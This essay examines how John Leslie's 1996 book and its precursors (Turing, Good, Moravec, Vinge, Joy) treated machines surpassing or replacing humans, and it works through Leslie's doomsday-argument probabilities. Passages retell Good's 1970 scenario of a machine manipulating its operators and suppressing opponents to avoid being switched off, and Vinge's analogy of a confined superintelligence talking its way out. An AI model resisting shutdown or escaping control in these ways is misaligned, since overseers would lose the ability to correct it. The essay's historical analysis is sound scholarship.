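# Artificial intelligence in three books on human extinction: Leslie (1996), Rees (2003) and Posner (2004)

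## The three books and the earlier idea of machines taking over

Between 1996 and 2004, the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner each published a general survey of the ways humanity might come to an end. They covered many hazards, including asteroids, nuclear war, engineered disease and accidents in physics laboratories, and tried to judge how likely each one was and what people could do about it. All three included machines that surpass or replace human beings. None of them worked on computers, but mathematicians, roboticists and science-fiction writers had been predicting such machines for decades, and by the 1990s an organised movement was looking forward to them. If the three took the worry from the same predecessors, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had reached it separately.

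Leslie taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Ontario and had written mainly on cosmology and on why the universe exists. Routledge published his book, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, in 1996. It catalogues the hazards and gives a long defence of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and Leslie developed. According to that argument, our place in the sequence of all human births makes early extinction more likely than we would otherwise think.

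Rees, a Cambridge astrophysicist, had been Britain's Astronomer Royal for eight years when his book came out in 2003, as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He wrote for the general reader and worried most about technologies that might let a small group, or one person, do harm on a scale once possible only for states.

Posner was a judge on the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and a leading figure in bringing economic reasoning into American law. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he applied that reasoning to disasters. He wanted governments to use cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

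### Turing and Good

The idea of machines displacing people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human except one. Anyone writing about extinction in the 1990s could have come across the idea in plays or films.

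Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, presented machine takeover as a sober forecast in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He gave no date and proposed no remedy. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even then we would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

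I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, proposed a mechanism for machines taking over. In a 1959 passage quoted by lukeprog, Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He wrote that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

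Good published the fuller argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine (now usually called a superintelligence) as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He did not show, however, that each round of design would improve the machines enough to produce an explosion.

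Good was hopeful at this point. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. He acknowledged the danger only in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations of the passage nearly always leave out the proviso, so a reader who knew Good only through them could easily miss that he saw any danger.

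Five years later, Good (1970) was more explicit in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, calling for an association to deal with the dangers and explaining why Turing's remedy of cutting the power might fail. In the passage, which lukeprog quotes at length, the machine recommends who its operators should be, advises paying them well, and picks older men who do not fear for their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if need be, imprisoned. The machine never resists by force, and each step looks like reasonable advice from a useful adviser. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

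By 1998 Good had turned pessimistic. Barrat found a biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Almost nobody knew of the note, so it is an unlikely source for Rees or Posner. They could more easily have known Good's published arguments, which other scientists also made. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of artificial intelligence as a field, thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines would come close to human intelligence and then stop. In a remark quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, he left open whether people could keep any control over them.

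### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, recast the takeover as a stage of evolution and welcomed it. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he pointed out that humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture, which they store in libraries and computers. Machines carry more of that culture every year. He argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies, and humanity will have lost its place to its "own artificial progeny". This is replacement, in which machines take over humanity's position, whether by force, by competition or because people welcome it.

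Moravec (1993) also gave dates in *The Age of Robots*. He compared the nerve circuits of the human retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that matching a retina takes a billion calculations a second. For the whole brain, he scaled this up to ten trillion. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected hardware to match the brain in less than fifty. He sketched four generations of robots between 2000 and 2040, with the abilities of reptiles, then mammals, then primates, then people. His calculations cover only hardware, but for software he relied on a much looser argument, that robotics would retrace the evolution of animal minds.

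In 1988, Moravec asked why we should hurry towards machines that threaten our existence. His answer, which lukeprog includes in the timeline, was that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike or the sun will expand, and that a larger and more competent culture has a better chance of coping. Surveys of extinction risks usually list such dangers, and Moravec saw intelligent machines as the protection against them.

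Moravec's views reached people well outside robotics. According to Platt's magazine profile *Superhumanism*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in *The New York Review of Books*. A philosopher or an astronomer could have come across those ideas in the *Review* without any contact with futurists.

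Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made "the singularity" the best-known name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in computers, in networks, through close links between people and computers, or through biology. Greater minds would then drive progress, including the creation of still greater minds at shorter and shorter intervals, and our present models of the future would become useless. Vinge cited both Good and Moravec, and complained that Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence without pursuing its most disturbing consequences.

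Much of the paper is about control. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, had agreed that superhuman intelligences would be a threat but believed that people could use them safely behind physical barriers or under built-in rules. Vinge disagreed. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house who can communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought competition would also defeat legal bans, which would only ensure that somebody else developed the machines first. Vinge saw human extinction as one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening.

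The house analogy assumes that a clever prisoner can always talk their way out. Vinge also acknowledged a larger uncertainty. If single nerve cells do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never happen.

### The Extropians, Kurzweil and Joy

Transhumanism is a movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits through technology. Its liveliest branch in the 1990s was the Extropians, libertarians who gathered around the Extropy Institute in California. According to Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), they hoped to abolish disease and even death, perhaps by uploading minds into computers, and wanted superintelligence as a means to that end. lukeprog dates their mailing list to 1991 and credits it with many ideas that later appeared in print, but its members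 had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so an outsider would have had to subscribe or know a subscriber to read them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk in 2002, joined in 1996 while studying in London. He co-founded the more academic World Transhumanist Association a year later. His doctoral dissertation was largely about the doomsday argument, a subject he shared with Leslie.

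Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for a machine that reads aloud to blind people, took these expectations to a mass audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the main themes to Moravec: computer hardware improves exponentially, machines reach human level and soon pass it, and people keep up only by merging with them. Kurzweil welcomed this future and added a timetable that others found easy to quote. He predicted that a computer costing $1,000 would match the capacity of a human brain around 2019 and of a thousand brains by 2029, and that by the end of the century there would no longer be a clear line between humans and machines.

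Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so his readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, he traced his alarm about new technologies to a chance meeting with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, and Joy came away sure that it understated the dangers.

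The passage that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions worked better, until society was so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. This would happen without machines seizing power or people surrendering it. In Good's scenario, by contrast, the machine talks people out of switching it off. Joy took an economic version of replacement from Moravec's later book *Robot*. In that version, robot industries in a free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, just as North American mammals wiped out most of South America's marsupials once a land bridge joined the continents.

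Joy then joined robots to two other technologies, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argued that all three can copy themselves and depend more on knowledge than on rare materials, so small groups or individuals could cause a catastrophe. He discussed grey goo, a hypothetical disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. He also thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. His remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research altogether, and he took as his model the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that policing such a ban in commercial laboratories would be far harder than policing weapons plants. His friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, was unmoved and told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. If a later author groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics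 together, dwells on self-copying and asks whether science should give up some kinds of knowledge, that author has very likely read Joy or someone who had read him.

### Two senses of independence

Joy's essay also shows that an author can be independent in two senses. Independence of source means reaching the idea of dangerous AI without taking it from transhumanist or futurist writers. Joy lacks this, and he names the evening, the book and the man he got the idea from. Independence of judgement means assessing the idea by the methods of another discipline and reaching a separate verdict, whether or not the idea was borrowed. Joy has a fair claim to this, because he reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's for reasons of his own, among them a career spent trying to make software reliable.

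Citations and acknowledgements are the best evidence of whether an author's sources were independent of the Extropian movement. Turing, a mathematician, and Good, a statistician, wrote before the Extropians existed, so an author who relied only on them would still count as independent. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil are the futurist literature. Joy criticized that literature but took most of what he wrote about robots from Kurzweil and Moravec, so an author who borrowed from him borrowed indirectly from them. A lack of citations proves little, because many films, plays and book reviews had carried the idea. Friendships, correspondence and shared conferences can fill some of the gaps.

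Leslie's book appeared three years before Kurzweil's and four before Joy's essay, so neither could have been a source for it, though Leslie could have read *Mind Children* and Vinge's paper. Rees and Posner could have read everything described above. Dates also help because the references went in both directions. Joy cited Leslie for the estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, referred his audience to Rees's book for a supply of "deadly disasters".

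An author's reasoning shows whether their judgement is independent. An argument that none of the earlier writers had made is good evidence of independence, and so is a conclusion that differs from the source's, if the author gives reasons for it. It also counts if an author asks the same questions about machines as about asteroids and epidemics, namely how probable the danger is, how soon it could come, how bad it would be and what prevention would cost. Repeating Moravec's or Kurzweil's dates without asking what they are based on would count against independence, however eminent the author.

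## Leslie's 1996 account of the dangers from computers

John Leslie's book came first of the three, and computers are one entry in its long catalogue of hazards. Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, reproduced the catalogue when he reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie began with seven risks that he considered well recognised: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, loss of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. He then gave sixteen that he thought people often failed to recognise. Seven are natural, among them volcanic eruptions, asteroids and nearby exploding stars. The other nine are man-made:

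1. unwillingness to rear children
2. genetic engineering
3. nanotechnology
4. "disasters connected with computers"
5. failure of some other technology, perhaps agricultural, that had become crucial to survival
6. a new big bang in a laboratory
7. an all-destroying phase transition, in which an experiment tips space itself into a different state
8. annihilation by extraterrestrials
9. "something-we-know-not-what"

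The last group covers risks from philosophy, such as Schopenhauer's pessimism. The list does not seem to be ordered by danger, since the man-made group begins with a reluctance to have children.

Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) cannot have given much space to "Disasters connected with computers", a heading that covers more than artificial intelligence. The book has seven chapters and about 310 pages, and it surveys the hazards in the first two chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers". If the chapters are of similar length and the second is divided evenly among its sixteen hazards, computers get two or three pages, and machines that replace people get some part of those. Even twice this estimate would be less than 2 percent of the book.

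Reviewers also paid little attention to the danger from computers. Bracewell, who had spent his career in electronics, quoted the computer entry but did not discuss it, and ended his review on population growth. John Allemang, in Quill and Quire's review of *The End of the World*, mentioned nanotechnology, comets and black holes but not intelligent machines, and thought that Leslie had given disproportionate space to the doomsday argument. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, covered the asteroids, plagues and physics accidents but did not mention computers.

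Leslie's most compact account of the dangers from computers is in *The end is nigh* (1996), a newspaper essay published a month before the book. About 140 of its roughly 1,600 words are on computers, compared with more than 200 on two possible accidents in particle physics. The passage on computers covers three separate dangers: computers that control nuclear weapons, information systems that might collapse, and machines that take humanity's place.

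### Weapons, networks and grey goo

Leslie wrote one sentence about nuclear weapons, saying that computers control them "to a degree kept secret from us". This secrecy makes the risk hard for outsiders to judge, because they cannot estimate how often a system will fail without knowing what it does. Some failures were already public. In June 1980 a faulty chip at the headquarters of North American air defence made warning screens show Soviet missiles that did not exist, and officers had minutes to work out that there was no attack. Allemang found Leslie's information on such false alarms "detailed and up-to-date".

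Computer scientists had been writing about this worry for years as a problem of reliability, independently of any predictions of thinking machines. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) asked how far society should depend on computer decisions, given what happens when critical systems break down or fail to do what people intended. He took nuclear command and control as the most pressing case. In this scenario, an unintelligent computer misreads a signal or has been programmed badly, and people with missiles believe it. The result would be a nuclear war, which Leslie had already placed at the top of his list, so the computer entry mostly adds another cause of nuclear war rather than a new kind of disaster.

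He was almost as brief about information systems, which he described as increasingly important and liable to "break down catastrophically". It is harder to see how this could end the human race. A collapse of banking, power and transport would kill a great many people, but to cause extinction it would have to kill everyone, including farmers who have never owned a computer. Bracewell raised the same difficulty about chemical pollution, asking whether people in thinly populated parts of the world might survive it, and reported Leslie's answer that some effects of pollution are global. Leslie's essay contains no such answer for computers. A breakdown could cause extinction only if everyone had come to depend on computers, or if it set off a worse disaster.

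Leslie later defended the point in a private reply to criticism from the philosopher Quentin Smith. Smith (1998) recorded the reply in a footnote to *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, his long critical notice of the book. Leslie pointed to press forecasts about the year 2000 problem, the fear that older programs, which stored the year as two digits, would fail at the turn of the century. In the most extreme of these forecasts, 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse whole societies. The American Defense Department had reportedly warned that some weapon systems might run out of control. The date passed with only minor failures, but governments and companies had spent heavily on repairs, so nobody can say how bad the failures would otherwise have been. Even the extreme forecasts went no further than paralysis, and only the runaway weapons come close to Leslie's subject, human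 extinction. When he had to support what he had said about computers, Leslie chose two examples of machines failing, crashes and runaway weapons.

The essay discusses computers alongside grey goo, a hypothetical disaster caused by tiny machines. Leslie explained that these machines could make many kinds of things, including copies of themselves, because each would carry its own highly miniaturised computer. Nobody knew how to build one, and he thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. Full-sized computers were already running weapons and information systems in 1996, so he called them "the main threat in the near future".

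In that phrase, Leslie was comparing large computers with tiny ones, not saying that he feared computers more than anything else in the short run. His survey of dangers in the same essay began with nuclear war and germ warfare, and in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) chose germ warfare as the most likely cause of premature extinction. He also did not say where the figure of two or three centuries came from, but it shows that he could be much more cautious about a technology than its enthusiasts were.

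### Replacement and the question of consciousness

In Leslie's account, machines could replace humans without malfunctioning. The danger comes from their working better than anyone had hoped. Leslie makes this argument in four sentences, each of which adds a step.

Leslie began by saying that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. This was a fair report of opinion. Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, granted that the best robots of the day had the intelligence of insects, but still expected robots to surpass humanity "in mind and body" in about fifty years.

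According to Leslie, several of these researchers suggested that it might then be a good thing if computers replaced "absolutely all of us", since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter than humans. The reasoning is that if a future is better the more happiness and understanding it contains, and machines can have more of both, then a future of machines is better than a future of people. On this view, sentiment is the only reason to prefer our own kind.

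Leslie then reported, without giving a name, that at least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. Moravec fits the description best. In a magazine profile the year before, Platt had portrayed him as a man who considered humanity's obsolescence desirable as well as inevitable and was preparing the way for it in his own laboratory.

Leslie finally remarked that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves". He offered no support for this, and it could mean several things. A programmer who favours replacement might give the machines that aim. Machines clever enough to follow the moral argument might find it convincing. They might also push people aside while doing something else, without any view about humanity. Each possibility would call for a different precaution.

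Some of the researchers imagined a gentler change, in which people turn into machines by stages. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) started from the wish for health and wisdom, moved on to replacing worn-out parts of the body, and ended with people replacing their brains entirely, using nanotechnology. Nobody need die, and each step resembles medical treatment. But whether people survive the replacement of their brains depends on whether the new brains are conscious, and this was the point Leslie chose to dispute.

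Leslie thought it "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, no matter how smart they became. If they were not, they could not have lives worth living, and a planet full of them, however busy, would be no better than an empty one. The advantages that the researchers had listed, such as a long life or a quick mind, would have no value, because a machine without experiences cannot be happy and nothing can be good or bad for it.

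Philosophers had doubted machine consciousness long before 1996. Leslie's use of the doubt depended on the rest of his ethics. Immediately after the passage on computers, he criticized philosophers who thought the whole purpose of ethics was to help whoever exists to get along. On their view, somebody who will never exist cannot have a right to be born, so the end of all intelligent life would wrong nobody. Leslie called this bad philosophy and a further threat to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". He believed that the good lives of future beings matter enormously, so he could not dismiss the admirers of machines by saying that beings who do not yet exist have no claim on us. If machines would be happier, he needed another reason not to count their happiness, and his reason was that they might not be conscious.

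Leslie's objection therefore depends on whether the machines would be conscious and happy. If they were shown to be, little in the essay would count against handing over to them. Reilly described the hopeful future in Leslie's book as one in which "the species (or conscious entities of its devising)" colonise space, a description that allows for artificial heirs as long as they are conscious. Leslie was defending conscious life, which for now means people and animals.

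Leslie's objection has force even if we only doubt that machines are conscious. Replacement could not be undone, and it would exchange beings who certainly have experiences for beings who may have none, so anyone who cares about the total of good lives has reason to wait until the question is settled. It may never be settled. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical account of the case for machine successors, includes the standard reply that once a machine behaves as an intelligent person does, we have the same evidence that it is conscious as we have for anyone's mind except our own. If so, Leslie's doubt about machines is no better founded than a doubt about one's neighbours. But human beings also share a kind of brain, and if that matters, behaviour alone cannot answer the question. The essay does not resolve this, and philosophers still disagree about the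 conclusion the reply was meant to support. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, examines whether extinction caused by a machine with the wrong values would be bad, and why.

Whether computers can be conscious has no bearing on whether they will replace human beings, though people often confuse the two questions. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops* rejects as a non sequitur the common argument that computers cannot replace human beings because they cannot reproduce human consciousness. Mammals replaced the dinosaurs without first copying all their attributes, and a machine might even gain by having no consciousness. Leslie avoided the mistake by using the doubt about consciousness to argue that replacement might be a catastrophe, never that it was unlikely. His position is darker than that of the enthusiasts, who expected worthy successors, or of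 the sceptics, who expected none, because he thought it possible that computers would replace human beings without being conscious.

### Where Leslie got the idea

In the essay, Leslie attributed both the idea of computers overtaking humans and the case for welcoming it to people in artificial intelligence. He named none of them there, but he had named two writers on the subject a year earlier, in a review of Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* for the London Review of Books in March 1995.

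Tipler is a cosmologist who believed that intelligent life would spread through the universe, take control of its final collapse and resurrect the dead as computer simulations. In the review, Leslie reported Tipler's estimate that computers would equal human intelligence by around 2030 and overtake it soon afterwards. Machines might then colonise space without us, and Tipler argued that they would be our rightful heirs, "our descendants, true persons". Leslie also cited *Mind Children* by Moravec, the best-known advocate of replacing humans with machines, for the suggestion that dense nuclear matter could form computers 10³⁰ times as powerful as the human mind. Leslie therefore knew of these ideas before his own book appeared.

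Leslie openly borrowed the idea of replacement by machines from futurists. Neither the essay nor the review mentions Good, Vinge or Minsky, which is weak evidence that he had not read them. Neither mentions Eric Drexler, but the phrase "grey goo" comes from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), so Leslie took at least part of his nanotechnology from the futurists too, perhaps at second hand. Engineers and students of nuclear strategy had raised the dangers from weapons computers and failing networks independently of the futurists.

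Leslie could have come across the futurists through his own field, without belonging to a transhumanist circle. Tipler had written *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* with John Barrow, a book on the kind of reasoning that Leslie worked on and that lies behind the doomsday argument. A philosopher of cosmology would have read Tipler as part of his job. By 1995 the idea of machine successors had appeared in that field, in a book with a lengthy appendix for scientists.

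Leslie's judgement was more his own. Tipler claimed that a computer weighing a hundred grams would soon be able to simulate ten thousand living, thinking people. A year after reporting this in a review, Leslie put machines built around highly miniaturised computers centuries away. In the review he had not challenged Tipler's talk of "true persons", and had concentrated on whether anyone could ever gather enough information to bring back the dead. In the essay he disputed the premise that clever machines would be persons in the sense that matters. He examined the forecast much less. He repeated the researchers' estimate of "during the coming century" without asking what supported it, though he explained in some detail why cosmic rays may not prove particle accelerators safe.

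### What the essay leaves out

Leslie wrote as if the main question about replacement were whether people ought to want it. Earlier writers had also asked whether people would have any say. *History of AI Risk Thought*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, credits Minsky with worrying in 1984 that it might be hard to make an artificial intelligence do what we want because we are bad at expressing what we truly desire. Good had written in 1970 that people would have to watch a machine's motivation, and Vinge had argued in 1993 that neither locks nor built-in rules would hold a superhuman mind. Leslie mentions none of these arguments in his essay, nor Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In his account, computers overtake us at some point within a hundred years, but he does not discuss whether that would take a decade or a few hours.

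The omission changes what one would do about the danger. If the threat comes from researchers with a mistaken theory of value, philosophers are the right people to correct it. But a machine could also end up with aims that nobody chose, and winning the argument about consciousness would not protect anyone from that. Leslie's remark that the computers might themselves work towards replacement comes close to this problem, but he did not raise it, and he said nothing about how one might give a machine goals, check them or correct them.

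Leslie still counted replacement by computers as a possible threat three years later. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) lists "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable" between nanotechnology and high-energy physics. It does not mention the weapons computers or failing networks of his 1996 account.

Leslie's 2002 article does not mention computers as a danger. It covers "just three" ways to become extinct, so the omission is not a retraction, but Leslie was free to choose his examples and picked pollution, germ warfare and the collapse of the vacuum. He gave the last several paragraphs, though he called it possibly "illusory". He also quoted an earlier book by Martin Rees, which said that caution over experiments that might cause such a collapse should be urged, "if not enforced". Leslie said he was all for enforcement. In 1996,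 when he reported that a scientist was working to replace the human race, he did not call for any similar enforcement.

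## Leslie's probability of extinction and what it implies for AI

Leslie also estimated the risk of human extinction from all the hazards he listed, not from computers alone. In his newspaper essay, he wrote that he had at first put the risk within five centuries at about 5 percent, then raised it to 40 percent after applying the doomsday argument to the hazards he already knew about.

### Tickets in an urn

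The argument relies on Bayes's rule, a theorem about how far new evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. One starts with the prior probability, which is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the evidence came in. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A) ÷ [P(A) × P(E given A) + P(B) × P(E given B)]

Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, and a large enough difference can overturn a low prior.

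Leslie liked to explain this with lotteries, and Reilly's review in *The Long View* repeats one of his examples. You have entered a lottery and think it 98 percent likely that a thousand people entered and 2 percent likely that ten did. Tickets are then drawn, and yours is among the first three. The chance of that was 3 in 10 with ten tickets and 3 in 1,000 with a thousand. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching chance gives 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for the small lottery and 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.00294 for the large one. The probability that only ten people entered therefore rises from 2 percent to about 67 percent.

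Carter and Leslie put human beings in place of the tickets, numbered in order of birth. In Bostrom's (1996) account, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, your own number is about sixty billion. That would be ordinary if 100 billion people will ever live, but very early if there will be many trillions. According to the argument, you should therefore raise your estimate of the chance that the total will be small, as you did with the lottery.

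### From 5 percent to 98 percent

Leslie's essay contains the numbers for this calculation, though he did not carry it out there. Because the population has grown so fast, about one in ten of all the humans born so far are alive now. If humanity died out soon, that proportion would stay roughly the same. If humanity survived for long enough at its present size, perhaps only one in 10,000 of all humans would have lived when we did. With a prior of 5 percent for early extinction, the two products are:

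- early extinction: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
- a long future: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095

Early extinction has 98 percent of the total probability. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, reached the same figure by comparing a total of 200 billion humans with a total of 200 trillion. Leslie also considered a future in which humanity colonises the galaxy and we are fewer than one in ten million of all humans who ever live, which would raise the probability of early extinction above 99.99 percent.

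The result depends much more on how long humanity would last if it avoided early extinction than on exactly when early extinction would come. Leslie's one in ten assumes extinction within about a century. If births continued at the present rate for five centuries before extinction, the proportion would be nearer one in twenty, but the result would still be 96 percent. For today's population to be one in 10,000 of the total, humanity would have to last for roughly half a million years at its present size. If it would otherwise last only another ten thousand years, today's population would be about one in 200 of the total, and the 5 percent would rise to about 51 percent.

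### Why Leslie stopped at 30 or 40 percent

The essay does not explain why Leslie's answer was 40 percent and not 98. In the book, his figure was even lower. He felt inclined to put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30 percent. He privately told Smith how he had reached this figure, and Smith recorded it in a footnote. Leslie started with a risk of 5 percent and raised it to 30 percent because of the doomsday argument. He did not raise it further because he thought the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

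In the lottery, the number of tickets is fixed before anyone draws one. If the future is open, there may not yet be any fact about how many humans there will be. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, illustrates this case with an urn of ten numbered balls. A coin toss decides whether somebody will add another 990 later. You draw ball number 5 before any are added. You would draw from the same ten balls however the coin fell, so you learn nothing about the final number. Franceschi built the example from an objection by William Eckhardt, who asked how a random selection could give proper weight to people not yet born. Leslie accepted that the argument is much weaker if the total is still unsettled.

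Leslie gave Smith no calculation to show how indeterminism led to 30 percent. One rough way to get there is to take a weighted average of the two answers, with about a one in four chance that humanity's fate is already fixed (98 percent) and a three in four chance that it is open (5 percent). The essay's 40 percent would need about a three in eight chance that it is fixed. Nothing suggests that Leslie did this, and a ten-point gap between two publications a month apart looks more like a change of mood than of method.

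Leslie later gave indeterminism more weight. In the abstract of his 1999 report, he described the world as "probably indeterministic" but still expected people who accept the weakened doomsday argument to become more pessimistic. By 2008, in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, he thought the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in an indeterministic world. Bostrom did not think indeterminism would seriously weaken the argument.

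### Bracewell's complaint and the missing figure for AI

In his review for Times Higher Education, Bracewell criticised the estimates for another reason. Leslie had discussed the separate risks at length but declined to combine them, on the grounds that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Actuaries routinely solve this problem by multiplying the chances of surviving each danger instead of adding up the chances of dying. For five independent dangers of 30 percent each, adding gives an impossible 150 percent, while multiplying gives a 17 percent chance of survival, and so an 83 percent risk. Bracewell pointed out that, given a probability distribution for each hazard, one can calculate the combined risk year by year and an average survival time, but Leslie had instead reported "merely what he feels inclined to say".

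The complaint is partly fair, but insurers have records of millions of deaths, and Leslie had no such record of extinctions caused by computers. His hazards also overlap, since a computer failure might kill people by starting a nuclear war. Even so, a separate figure for each hazard would have shown readers how much he feared computers compared with disease or asteroids.

Neither the essay nor the reviews by Bracewell and Reilly give such a figure for computers. Leslie's 5 percent "guesstimate" covered every hazard on his list, so he must have put the risk from computers at no more than 5 percent before applying the doomsday argument, and presumably at much less. Replacement by machines was only one part of that risk.

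The doomsday argument does not supply the missing number either. It raises the probability of early extinction from every cause, and by the same factor if every cause would leave the world without observers. If computers accounted for a tenth of Leslie's 5 percent, or half a percentage point, they would also account for a tenth of his 30 percent, or three points. A contributor to the online magazine Edge made the same point about artificial intelligence, arguing that our being typical observers implies that humanity will probably end within a million years, but not that machines will end it.

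Leslie was a little more definite about timing. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes him calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger", after which humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting for many millennia. The AI researchers he cited expected computers to overtake humans within that period, but on his account most of the other man-made hazards might arrive then too.

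### Whether intelligent machines count

Replacement by machines differs from the other hazards because something intelligent might be left afterwards. The effect of the doomsday argument then depends on the reference class, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself. If the class includes intelligent machines, a vast machine civilisation would make us extraordinarily early members of it, so the argument makes that future less likely. If the class excludes them, it ends when the last human dies, so the argument makes early replacement more likely.

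Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that Leslie's 5 percent consists of a 4 percent chance that humanity dies out and leaves nothing, and a 1 percent chance that machines replace us and then flourish in numbers as large as those of a long human future. Using his one in ten and one in 10,000, Bayes's rule gives:

| Outcome | Before the argument | After it, if machines do not count | After it, if machines count |
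|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction, no successors | 4% | 79% | 98% |
| Replacement by flourishing machines | 1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Long human future | 95% | 2% | 2% |

The evidence about computers is the same in both cases, yet the probability of replacement differs by a factor of about 800.

Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the problem by email in August 1998. If biological and machine minds share a reference class, Bostrom wrote in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* (1998), then finding that you are biological suggests that machines will not vastly outnumber us. If the two kinds are fundamentally different, he suspected that there might be "some kind of loophole for the transhumanist". Having only a few very long-lived machines would not obviously avoid the problem, because, as he had suggested in an earlier message, one should arguably count moments of observers' lives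 instead of observers. A single machine lasting a million years would then weigh as much as thousands of human beings.

Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, tested the choice of reference class on a toy universe with four places and five moments in time. He compared four equally likely histories, in which humans never evolve, evolve and quickly die out, spread and then die out, or spread and become spacefaring posthumans. A human living early can rule out only the first. If the class contains only humans, the doomsday reasoning makes quick extinction 60 percent likely and the posthuman future 20 percent likely. Adding posthumans to the class raises the chance of quick extinction to 68 percent (Hanson printed 72, an arithmetic error) and lowers that of the posthuman future to about 10. Adding monkeys as well lowers the chance of quick extinction to 32 percent. Hanson could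 find no satisfactory principle for choosing among these classes.

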